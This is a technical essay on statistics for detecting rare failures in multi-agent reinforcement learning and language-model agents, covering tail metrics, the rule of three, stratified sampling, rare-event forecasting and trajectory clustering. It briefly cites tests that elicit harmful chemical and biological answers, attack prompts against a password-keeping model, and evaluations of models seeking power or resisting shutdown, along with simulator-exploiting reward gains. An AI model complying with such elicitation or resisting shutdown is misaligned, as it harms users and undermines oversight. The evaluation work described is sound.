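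General measures of dependence between agents can be used without deciding in advance what to count. Grupen measured how much information simulated pursuers passed to one another through their positions. The best-coordinated teams exchanged up to 0.375 bits per step on average, and the figure rose as the pursuers became slower relative to their target, which made teamwork more necessary. Grupen also altered what the agents' networks represented about their teammates, and used the resulting drop in performance to distinguish teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently.

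Dependence measures show whether agents affect one another, but not whether the effect is good. Robots that give way to each other and robots that block each other both score high. Averaging a dependence measure over all steps and episodes also dilutes the effect of a rare jam, just as averaging returns does.

### Statistics that discard the extremes

Much of the advice on evaluating reinforcement learning addresses another problem, that training is expensive and researchers can afford only a few runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs were typical and that many reported improvements could be luck. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and checked how much the results would have varied with fewer runs. The mean over games can depend on a few games with huge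 scores. The median is unstable with few runs, and an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean instead of the mean or median. Researchers rank the scores from all runs and tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the remaining half. The result is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

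The interquartile mean is useful for comparing the typical performance of two algorithms, but averaging and trimming both hide rare failures. In the Atari study, each run's score was already an average over 100 episodes, so a single bad episode barely changed it. The interquartile mean then discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, including those of the worst runs. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs produce robots that jam in every episode. With 100 test episodes per run, the plain mean falls by 10 points but the interquartile mean falls by only about 0.15, and it would still fall by about 0.15 if each jam lowered the score by 10,000 points.

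In addition to this number, Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold, which shows the worst runs. Engineers could draw the same plot for single episodes, but the jams would lower the curve only from 1 to 0.9999, a change too small to see on an ordinary axis.

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues applied this advice to teams of agents in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), where MARL means multi-agent reinforcement learning. Of the 75 papers they surveyed, a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. By default, their protocol uses ten training runs, with 32 test episodes after every 10,000 steps of training. Researchers then take the best joint policy found during training, test it for 320 episodes, rescale the results to lie between 0 and 1, and combine them across tasks using the interquartile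 mean.

A training run of 2 million steps, the protocol's default for algorithms that reuse old experience, includes 200 of these tests, so ten runs produce 2,000 averages from 64,000 episodes. If the invented robots jammed at their usual rate throughout, about six of those episodes would contain a jam. Each jam would lower the average of its 32 episodes by about 3.1 points. The standard error of each average is 1.8 points, so nearly 80 of the 2,000 would fall that far by chance. The final tests of the ten runs, 320 episodes in total, would usually contain no jam.

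The protocol was designed to make comparisons between algorithms fair, and it covers only cooperative tasks. One of its less prominent recommendations, that researchers publish their raw evaluation data, is more useful here because it would let others look for bad episodes, as long as the data include each episode's return and not just the averages.

Recent papers still use the interquartile mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) makes it the main measure because outliers can make an agent's typical performance look better than it is. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the best and worst quarters of runs at each point in training and smooths the curve with a rolling mean. The smoothing would flatten a brief collapse even in the runs that remain.

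### Summaries of the worst episodes

Some statistics are designed to describe bad outcomes. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the spread of results from risk, by which they mean how heavy and how long the lower tail is. They measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and acknowledge that this cuts off the tails. For risk they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance:

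CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α]

Here X is the return and q_α is the value that a share α of returns fall below. With α = 0.05, CVaR is the average of the worst 5% of returns. Chan and colleagues calculate CVaR across training runs, to measure how bad the worst runs are, and across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. In their tests on Atari games and simulated robots, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

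Whether CVaR reveals a jam depends on α. Suppose that the invented robots' ordinary returns follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and that one of 10,000 episodes contains a jam:

| Summary of 10,000 episodes (invented) | Usual value without a jam | Change caused by one jam | Usual sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 0 | −0.001 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
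| 5th percentile | −16.4 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −20.6 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Average of the worst 1% | −26.7 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% | −33.7 | −7 | 1.2 |
| Minimum | about −39 | about −60 | 3 |

The worst 5% of episodes still includes 499 ordinary ones, which make the jam hard to notice. It stands out only when the tail fraction is nearly as small as the event rate, which the engineers don't know beforehand. The 5th percentile barely changes, and a much worse jam wouldn't change it further, because it depends on how many returns fall below it, not how low they are.

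The minimum works best in this example, but it has weaknesses. It usually falls as the sample grows, from about −32 in 1,000 ordinary episodes to about −49 in a million, so engineers should compare minima only between samples of the same size. A single logging error can produce a false alarm. Worse failures can also hide the jam. If the robots dropped a pallet in 1 of every 1,000 episodes and lost 150 points each time, the ten worst episodes would typically all involve dropped pallets. Keeping a list of the hundred lowest returns, with links to the recordings, would deal with most of these problems.

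A team that gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the simulator will have unusually high returns, so researchers should examine the highest returns as well as the lowest. Behaviour that doesn't affect the reward will not reliably appear at either extreme. To find it, the engineers need to calculate minima and maxima of something else, such as the time that all four robots stand still together.

Some recent papers report tail statistics. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) calculates CVaR over repeated episodes of each trained policy. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies epidemic control, found that the mean of the mean rewards could not distinguish the algorithms, because it varied little between them and the simulation was noisy. The paper combines CVaR and the interquartile range with measures specific to the problem. These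 two examples do not establish how common tail statistics are.

### Results split by condition

Splitting the results into groups can make a rare event visible while still using the mean. Suppose all four robots are in the corridor in about 16 of 10,000 episodes. One jam among those 16 lowers their mean return by 6.25 points. With the ordinary standard deviation of 10, the standard error for 16 episodes is 2.5, so the drop is 2.5 standard errors, compared with 0.1 across all 10,000 episodes.

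In hide-and-seek, for example, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. An average over all team sizes conceals this difference, which probably explains why the hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to stop box surfing.

The choice of test conditions can change which algorithm looks best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed results from StarCraft battle maps that researchers often use to test teams of agents. Across 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX beat an older one, VDN. When they kept only six of those maps, two easy, two medium and two hard, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. Reporting each map separately would let readers see which maps produce the difference.

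Engineers can split results only by conditions they have recorded, and they may not know which ones matter. If they try every combination of layout, battery level and robot position, some groups will look bad by chance. Among 1,000 groups with nothing wrong, about six would fall at least 2.5 standard errors below their expected mean. A low group mean is therefore a reason to review the recordings or run more episodes under the same conditions, but it does not by itself prove a fault.

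## How many sessions to sample, and what finding nothing means

Averages can hide an event, so engineers often have to look for it in individual sessions and decide how many to record. That number depends on the event rate, which they seldom know beforehand. If they check many sessions and find nothing, they can use the same relationship between rate and number of sessions to work out how common the event could still be.

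### The chance of seeing an event at least once

If sessions are independent and an event has rate p, one session lacks the event with probability 1 − p, and n sessions all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one event in n sessions) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The invented corridor jam has p = 0.0001, so a sample of 10,000 episodes misses it 37% of the time. Such samples contain one jam on average, but some contain two or more, so others must contain none. This average is easy to confuse with the probability of seeing at least one jam. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. A footnote treats the expected number of harmful answers a day, which is 1, as the probability of at least one, which is 63%.

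To have a 95% chance of seeing the event, engineers need (1 − p)^n to be 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For the jam, n is 29,956 episodes. A 99% chance would take 46,050.

| Event rate | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 299 |
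| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | about 3 million |

Thirty thousand gridworld episodes are cheap, but thirty thousand long sessions of language-model agents are not.

### What a clean sample rules out

Now suppose that n sessions contained no event. A high event rate would make that result unlikely, so engineers can look for the rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

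(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the upper 95% bound on the event rate, and the approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature has discussed it since 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With ten sessions, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation gives 30%, but the gap shrinks quickly as the number of sessions grows. For other confidence levels, only the 0.05 has to change, according to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n.

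After 10,000 clean episodes, the engineers in the invented warehouse can rule out jam rates above 3 in 10,000. The bound is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 10,000, but it isn't very reassuring, because a warehouse running 1,000 episodes a day at the upper bound would have about two jams a week.

The bound is not an estimate of the rate, because an event that has never happened and one that happens in 1 session of 10,000 can both be absent from a sample, and the bound is then the same for both. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators' use of the rule can make unobserved side effects look more frequent than they are. Estimating the rate as 0/n errs in the other direction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that an underestimate can lead auditors to miss a real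 failure, while an overestimate can waste their effort. The best method in their tests depended on which of these errors they penalised more. For a jam that endangers people, the upper bound is the better number to plan with.

The bound alone does not establish a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That conclusion also requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the probability is about 95%, but the chance that the next n sessions will also be clean is only about one half.

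If reviewers would have noticed any unwanted behaviour and saw none, the bound applies to the combined rate of all such behaviours, but only under the conditions sampled. If an older robot model took part in 100 of the 10,000 episodes, the bound for episodes with that robot is 3 in 100. After retraining, the count restarts from zero because the earlier episodes came from different policies. To show with 95% confidence that a repair has brought the jam rate below 1 in 10,000, the engineers need 29,956 episodes from the repaired robots without a jam.

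Sometimes the question is about a finite archive rather than future sessions. *Missing data as data* argues that finding no cases is much stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. Suppose reviewers read 9,000 of 10,000 archived episodes, chosen at random, and find no jams. If the archive contained a single jam, they had only a 10% chance of missing it. But for the robots' future jam rate, the 9,000 episodes give the usual bound of 3/9,000.

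### Events that reviewers miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The formulas so far account for the number of sessions but assume that reviewers notice every event.

If reviewers have recall r, they find the event in a session with probability pr. They therefore need about

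n ≈ 3/(pr)

sessions, and a review that finds nothing gives an upper bound of 3/(nr). With a recall of 60%, finding the jam takes about 50,000 episodes instead of 30,000. False alarms do not change this number if someone checks every flagged session, although they add to the work.

This correction assumes that each event has an independent chance of being noticed. Suppose instead that a program recognises either all jams or none, depending on whether its author thought of that pattern, and that there is a 60% chance the author did. Its average recall is again 60%, but the chance of finding a jam can never exceed 60%, however many sessions the program checks. Reviewing some sessions by a different method protects against this better than adding sessions does. Engineers can also measure recall by mixing known jams into the sessions, provided that the known jams resemble the unknown ones.

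### Sessions that are not independent

Ten thousand recordings may contain far fewer than ten thousand independent chances for an event to occur. Parallel simulators that start from the same seed may record identical episodes, and agents that read the same messages may all make the same mistake.

When sessions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the occurrence of the event in any two members of a group, the formula that Begin and colleagues applied to forecasters gives an effective sample size:

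n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, 10,000 transcripts might come from 200 groups of 50 language-model agents, each group with its own message channel. With a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the transcripts are equivalent to about 926 independent ones. If none of them contains the event, the upper bound on its rate is about 3 in 926, which is 10.8 times the bound of 3 in 10,000 that independent transcripts would give.

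The formula describes how precisely one can estimate a rate. For the chance of seeing an event at all, it gives the least favourable case. A correlation of 0.2 can arise when every affected group has the event in about 11 of its 50 transcripts. The affected transcripts then lie in about one eleventh as many groups as they would if each were in a different group, so a sample of groups is more likely to miss them all. But the same correlation can arise when most events are the only one in their group and a few groups have the event in all 50 transcripts. The chance of seeing a rare event is then about the same as with 8,000 independent transcripts.

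Nobody can measure ρ for an event that has not yet occurred. The cautious choice is to treat each group as one session, which is natural when its agents share an environment. Two hundred sessions without the event then give an upper bound of 1.5% on its probability per session, without assuming anything about correlation inside the groups.

Episodes from the same training run share the policies that the run produced. If one run in ten develops a certain behaviour, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of including it is

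ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

or 29 after rounding up, however many episodes each run supplies. The ten runs in the protocol of Gorsane and colleagues would miss it 35% of the time.

The number of episodes per run still affects the chance of recognising an affected run. If the behaviour appears in 1 of every 100 episodes of an affected run, 299 episodes per run will reveal it 95% of the time, and the engineers need 30 runs. With 100 episodes per run, they would recognise only 63% of affected runs and need 46 runs. The second plan uses about half as many episodes (4,600 instead of 8,970) but about 50% more runs, so it makes sense only if training takes few resources compared with recording and reviewing episodes.

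### Sampling some kinds of session more often

Random sampling spends most of its effort on ordinary sessions. If engineers know that some conditions are riskier, they can divide sessions into groups, called strata, and take more from the risky ones. The overall rate then has to be a weighted sum:

p_estimated = W_1 · x_1/n_1 + W_2 · x_2/n_2 + …

where n_1 is the number of sessions sampled from the first stratum, x_1 is the number of those with the event, and W_1 is the stratum's share of all sessions in ordinary use.

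In a variation on the invented warehouse, 5% of episodes take place during a rush and account for 80% of the jams. The overall rate is still 1 jam in 10,000 episodes, but it is 1 in 625 during a rush and about 1 in 47,500 in quiet episodes. A random sample of 10,000 episodes would include about 500 from a rush and contain one jam on average. If the engineers instead sample 5,000 rush episodes and 5,000 quiet ones, they can expect about eight jams, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 3,300.

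Suppose that they find eight, all during a rush. Dividing 8 by 10,000 would exaggerate the overall rate eightfold. The weighted estimate is

0.05 × 8/5,000 + 0.95 × 0/5,000 = 0.00008

or 0.8 in 10,000, close to the true rate. An equivalent method is to give each rush episode a weight of 0.1, since the sample contains ten times too many of them, and each quiet episode a weight of 1.9.

With these weights, one jam in a quiet episode would add 1.9 in 10,000 to the estimate, more than all eight rush jams together. Even if none of the 5,000 quiet episodes had a jam, the rule of three would still allow a jam rate of up to 6 in 10,000 in quiet episodes, which would add 5.7 in 10,000 to the overall rate. The stratified sample is therefore good at finding jams but poor at showing that they are rare overall. To bound the overall rate tightly, the engineers also need many quiet episodes.

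The method works only if the sample includes every stratum and the engineers know each one's share of ordinary use. They must also assign episodes to strata by something other than the outcome, such as the number of orders at the start. They can then recalculate the rate when conditions change. If rushes grew from 5% to 10% of episodes but each rush was no more dangerous, the rush term would double to 1.6 in 10,000.

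Companies that test language models face a similar choice. OpenAI compares targeted evaluations with deployment simulation, in which a new model answers prompts from a sample of real conversations. It considers the simulation more representative of the risks users will commonly meet, and targeted evaluations better for rare but severe ones. Weights can be used to combine results from the two only if someone knows how often the targeted situations occur in real use. Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual sessions instead of whole strata.

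### Estimating what is still unseen

Reviewers also find events that nobody was looking for. They can count the kinds of event they have seen exactly once to help estimate how much they have yet to see.

Take 2,000 invented sessions, each with at most one kind of unusual event. Reviewers find 14 kinds once, 5 kinds twice and a few kinds more often. Writing f_1 for the number of kinds seen once, the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

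P(next session shows a new kind) ≈ f_1/n = 14/2,000 = 0.7%

The reason is that the next session is in much the same position as a session removed from the sample. A removed session's event would be new to someone who had read the other 1,999 only if it was a one-off, which is true of 14 of the 2,000 sessions. The estimated chance that the next session shows a new event is therefore about 0.7%. The standard error is about 0.24 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 0.4% or 1%.

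The statistician Anne Chao's lower bound concerns the number of unseen kinds, f_0, and also uses f_2, the number seen twice:

f_0 ≥ f_1² / (2 f_2) = 196/10 = 19.6

So about 20 or more kinds remain unseen. We can derive the formula by assuming that all the rare kinds are equally common. If each occurs λ times on average in a sample of this size, the chance of not seeing a given kind is e^(−λ), of seeing it once λe^(−λ), and of seeing it twice λ²e^(−λ)/2. Then f_1 is about λf_0 and f_2 is about λf_1/2, and eliminating λ gives f_0 = f_1²/(2f_2). If the rates differ, there are probably more unseen kinds than this, because very rare kinds add to f_0 but hardly at all to f_1 or f_2. A sample cannot give an upper limit on the number of unseen kinds, since there could always be a thousand kinds that each occur once in a billion sessions.

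The bound holds on average, but with only five kinds seen twice, a small change in that count changes the result considerably. It would have been 33 with three kinds seen twice and 12 with eight. If no kind has been seen twice, the formula divides by zero. A corrected version, f_1(f_1 − 1)/(2(f_2 + 1)), still works in that case, and gives 15 in this example.

Together the two results suggest how rare the unseen kinds are. If exactly 20 kinds share the 0.7%, each occurs on average in about 1 in 2,900 sessions, and another 2,000 sessions would reveal about ten of them. Neither number shows whether an unseen kind is harmless or dangerous.

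Both methods assume independent sessions with fixed event rates, and reviewers who sort events into kinds consistently. If three of the 14 one-off events were the same jam described in different words, f_1 would fall to 11, the estimated chance of a new kind to 0.55%, and Chao's bound to 12. Reviewers who lump different failures together cause the opposite error. If a session can contain several kinds, f_1/n estimates the average number of new kinds in the next session, which can be higher than the probability of seeing at least one.

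Dependence between sessions can make the unseen part look smaller than it is. A kind that appears 30 times in a single batch does not count as a one-off, even though one chance draw produced all 30 appearances. Counting the batches in which each kind appears, instead of the sessions, corrects for this.

Event rates can change while agents are still learning. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, box surfing appeared long after the first shelters. A Good–Turing estimate from the shelter-building stage could have estimated the chance of seeing new behaviour from those agents, but not from later versions that had learned more. Old behaviours also disappear during training, so counts pooled over many stages may not match the agents at any one stage. Engineers should therefore freeze the policies before they sample. For language-model agents, they should also save and reset any memory that carries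 over between sessions and affects behaviour.

### Forecasting from near misses

All these methods record only whether an event occurred. But a session in which the event almost occurred is more informative than an ordinary one, and a forecast can use that extra information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using small sets of queries to predict the worst result in sets up to a thousand times larger.

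They begin with each query's elicitation probability p_i, the probability that the model's answer to query i shows the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a dangerous request nearly every time but still have a 0.1% chance of complying. If a deployment consists of n queries with one answer each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption that all the probabilities are equal. The result can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

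The forecast itself has three steps. First, the researchers convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small values. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Finally they extend the line. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be near the one that a share 1/n of queries exceeds:

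ψ_n = −(log n + b)/a

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the largest values from many different distributions behave alike. But the theory predicts a straight line for only one of its three families of distributions, and the researchers rely on their experiments to show that this family suits language models.

The risk can grow quickly along such a line. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, 1 query in 100 scores above −2 (a probability of 0.06%) and 1 in 1,000 scores above −1.5 (1.1%). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the expected highest score by 0.5, so in a deployment of 100,000 queries the highest score should be about −0.5, a probability of 19%.

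Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of these and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

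The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. Results were also better for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

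In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on a harder case, the probability that a model's answer to a real toxic prompt begins with an offensive word. The prompts were marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Fitting the line to 44 prompts gave forecasts that were too low for all eleven models, by factors between 5 and 246. Each factor is a median over 200 random draws at the deployment size that gave the worst result for that model, so it does not describe a typical error. The 44 prompts were also fewer than the 100 or more queries that Jones and colleagues used. In another test, with 5,000 prompts to fit and 50,000 to predict, four of five scores gave forecasts that were too high on average.

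Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Some of it is noise in the few highest scores, which affects every model. A tail that curves away from the straight line pushes the forecast up or down, depending on the direction of the curve. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If that kind makes up a share ε of all inputs, a test set of m inputs misses it while a deployment of N contains it with probability

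(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

They built such a case for a reinforcement learning agent that crosses a grid. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps and the rest contain none. With 96 layouts in the test and 1,920 in deployment, the formula gives an 82% chance that layouts with traps appear in deployment but not in the test. In most tests, therefore, the line describes only the layouts without traps.

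The corridor jam poses the same problem. An engineer might score invented episodes by how long the robots hold one another up, then extrapolate from those scores to estimate how often a permanent jam occurs. But the full corridor occurs in only 0.16% of episodes, so 45% of 500-episode test sets would contain none, and the engineer may learn little about what four robots would do from short waits between two. A 95% chance of including a full corridor requires 1,871 episodes. Scoring near misses is still worthwhile, because the same chance of seeing a jam requires 29,956 episodes, but extrapolation can't reduce the number needed to include a full corridor.

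Scoring near misses can also require many samples. Angell and colleagues posed 313 harmful requests to five language models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74.0%. One answer per request reveals little about how likely that request is to elicit compliance. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. A new starting state is at least as useful as repeating an old one for estimating an overall event rate, but a forecast from near misses needs the repeats to score each state.

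Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among unseen requests well, using the observed distribution of risks without extrapolating beyond it. This was an easier test because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the test set. It was also easier because the 7,725 requests were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so a random split puts versions of nearly every original in both sets.

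None of these experiments involved groups of agents. To use the method on groups, engineers would need a score for whole sessions that rises steadily as the agents approach the event, and they would have to check on large samples that the score's tail is straight. They would also need test sessions that resemble those in deployment, a resemblance that Jones and colleagues assumed throughout. Schwarzer and Niekum tested what happens when this assumption fails, using a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

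## Sorting sessions by computer

Engineers need about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording at least one invented corridor jam, and most teams can't watch that many. Programs can reduce the work by grouping similar sessions or by putting the most unusual ones first. Either way, the recordings have to preserve what the agents did together.

### What to record

*TrajAD* (2026) treats the record of a single language-model agent as an instruction I, followed by a thought r, an action a and an observation o at each of n steps:

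T = {I, (r_1, a_1, o_1), …, (r_n, a_n, o_n)}

Four such records are not enough to reconstruct a session, because one agent's step 12 may come before or after another's. Suppose the invented robots' clocks differ by up to five steps. A jam of 40 steps would still appear as at least 35 steps of simultaneous standstill, but nobody could tell which robot stopped first. A simultaneous standstill of four steps might not appear in the log at all.

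Most simulators avoid this problem because all agents act in the same time step. Language-model agents work at their own pace, so their logs need to record both when each message was sent and when the recipient read it, because a message cannot have influenced an action that the agent took before reading it.

| What to record | What it can show (invented warehouse) |
|---|---|
| One clock for all agents | Whether all four robots stood still at once, and which stopped first |
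| Each agent's observations | Whether a robot that kept driving could detect the one in front |
| Each agent's actions | Whether a robot was waiting or was trying to move and could not |
| Messages, with sender, recipient and both times | Whether two robots had each signalled the other to go first |
| State of the environment | Whether a dropped pallet lay in the corridor |
| Starting state, random seeds, and versions of policies and software | Whether the jam happens again when engineers replay the episode |

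*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides 5,200 recorded sessions of language-model teams. The log for each step records which agent acted, the type of action, the incoming and outgoing messages, and technical data such as response time. This is enough for these teams because they follow a fixed workflow. For agents that edit shared files, the log would also need to include the files' contents.

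Simple simulators produce little data. If each invented robot needs ten numbers per step, 100,000 episodes of 200 steps fill about 3.2 gigabytes. For larger simulations, engineers can store only the last row of the table and replay the episodes that interest them. Sessions of language-model agents rarely replay exactly, so engineers have to log them in full from the start. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest saving only trajectories that differ from behaviour already found. Engineers who do this should still count the sessions they discard.

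### From trajectories to clusters

The Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer, which Omidshafiei and colleagues developed at Google, groups trajectories by the behaviour they contain. It uses recorded states and actions, without rewards or access to the agents' networks, so engineers can apply it to agents that somebody else trained.

The Analyzer consists of several neural networks. The joint encoder compresses a whole trajectory τ into a vector z_ω of four or eight numbers, which represents the joint behaviour. A local encoder produces a separate vector z_i for each agent i from the same trajectory. Another network predicts each action of agent i from the current state and z_i, which it can do well only if z_i contains information about how that agent behaves.

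Training adjusts all the networks together to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = E[Σ log π_i(a_i | s, z_i)] − β E[Σ D(q(z_i | τ) ‖ p(z_i | z_ω))] − β E[D(q(z_ω | τ) ‖ p(z_ω))]

E is an average over trajectories. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The encoders produce distributions, written q, and the program draws the vectors from them.

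The first term is the log probability that the reconstructed policy π_i gives to the action the agent took, summed over all agents and time steps. It is high when the vectors contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

The second term penalizes local vectors that the joint vector does not predict. Here p(z_i | z_ω) is the network's prediction about agent i given only the joint behaviour. Without this penalty, the description of the team and the descriptions of its members could be unrelated.

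The third term penalises joint vectors that do not fit p(z_ω), a mixture of eight bell curves. This pushes trajectories towards a few groups. The weight β was 0.0001 or 0.01, and the larger value made the groups overlap more.

After training, the researchers passed every trajectory through the encoders, looked for vectors that lay close together, and plotted them in two dimensions. People still had to look at the trajectories in each cluster to find out what the agents were doing.

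The first test used three agents that start in the middle of a plane with three equally distant hills and earn rewards for climbing any of them. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the agents 50 times and saved a 50-step trajectory after every 200 steps of training, 25,000 in all. Some clusters contained early trajectories in which the agents had not yet settled on a hill. In one of the other clusters, all three agents went to the top-left hill, and in another, two went to the bottom-left hill and one to the right. The two training runs mentioned earlier, with similar returns but different behaviour, lay far apart in the joint plot. The local plots showed that this was because agents 0 and 2 behaved differently in the two runs, while agent 1 behaved the same way in both.

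A second game had two agents and two regions, A and B. The agents earned a reward when each was in a region, unless both chose B. Each agent learned to visit A in some runs and B in others, which allows four combinations, but the Analyzer found only the three that earn a reward. The joint clusters therefore reflected which combinations were common in the data. In one training run, the team kept switching between two clusters, and the switching could be traced to agent 1 from the local vectors.

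Describing the team and its members separately was useful mainly for this kind of tracing. A simpler version with only a joint vector formed equally compact clusters, although it predicted the agents' actions much less accurately. A joint vector also leaves out a good deal. A small network given only this vector correctly classified the agents' final spread into one of five classes in 54% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

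The researchers then studied OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, using policies from four stages of training that OpenAI had labelled as running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games from each stage, with two hiders and two seekers in each game, then shuffled the recordings and trained the Analyzer on them without the labels. The clusters in the resulting plots matched the labels well. Seekers from the running and chasing stage stood out most clearly, while fort building and ramp defence lay closer together, perhaps because hiders in both stages are hard to reach.

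This is good evidence that the method can recover distinct behaviours that people recognise. But each behaviour made up a quarter of the data, so the test does not show whether the Analyzer would separate a behaviour that appeared in only one of 400 games.

### How clusters lose single cases

The Analyzer's objective is an average, so a single jam among 10,000 episodes has a weight of one in 10,000. The networks can represent it badly with almost no effect on the objective.

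Simpler methods have the same bias. K-means, one of the most common, places a chosen number of centres so that the sum of squared distances from each case to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Suppose that engineers use it to sort the invented episodes into two clusters by return. Giving the jam its own cluster removes one large squared distance. Splitting the ordinary episodes into a better and a worse half removes thousands of small ones, and for a bell curve this reduces their sum by about 64%. With n ordinary episodes, the jam gets its own cluster only if it lies more than roughly

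√(0.64n) = 0.8√n

standard deviations from the mean. That is 8 for 100 episodes but 80 for 10,000. The jam, at about ten standard deviations, would stand alone in the small sample and disappear into the worse half in the large one. Asking for more clusters helps, but then there are more clusters to inspect.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, repeated earlier experiments in which a single agent crosses a grid, and found that one pattern disappeared as the sample grew. With 60 trajectories, they found the three patterns that the original researchers had described, such as falling into lava, and a new one, in which all trajectories in a cluster had the same length. With 250 trajectories, the three original patterns were still there but the new one was gone, whichever of two clustering algorithms they used. They suggest that the new pattern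 disappeared because the number of clusters stayed the same. With ten clusters, the average cluster would have grown from 6 trajectories to 25.

The experiment had only one agent, and the lost pattern was a property of whole clusters rather than a rare event. The result still shows that more data can make a clustering less detailed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also warn that the clusters may change from one run of the code to the next, and in the Atari game Seaquest they could recover only one of the three behaviours from the original study. Engineers should therefore repeat a clustering with other random seeds and numbers of clusters before they rely on it.

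Some clustering algorithms form clusters only where enough cases lie close together, and label isolated cases as noise. A one-off event will usually be among the noise. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, used such an algorithm to study a single agent that drives a car out of a valley. It labelled many pieces of trajectory as noise, so they assigned each of these to the nearest cluster. That was reasonable for mapping the agent's behaviour across all situations, but a search for rare events should start with the cases labelled as noise.

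A short event can also get lost because the rest of its session is ordinary. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) cut the trajectories of single agents into segments, then cluster the segments by how similar they are and how often one follows another. They explain that clustering only by how often one segment follows another can split one behaviour into several clusters or merge two behaviours that often occur in succession. Segments make a brief jam easier to isolate, but each session then produces many items to check.

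### Ranking sessions by how unusual they are

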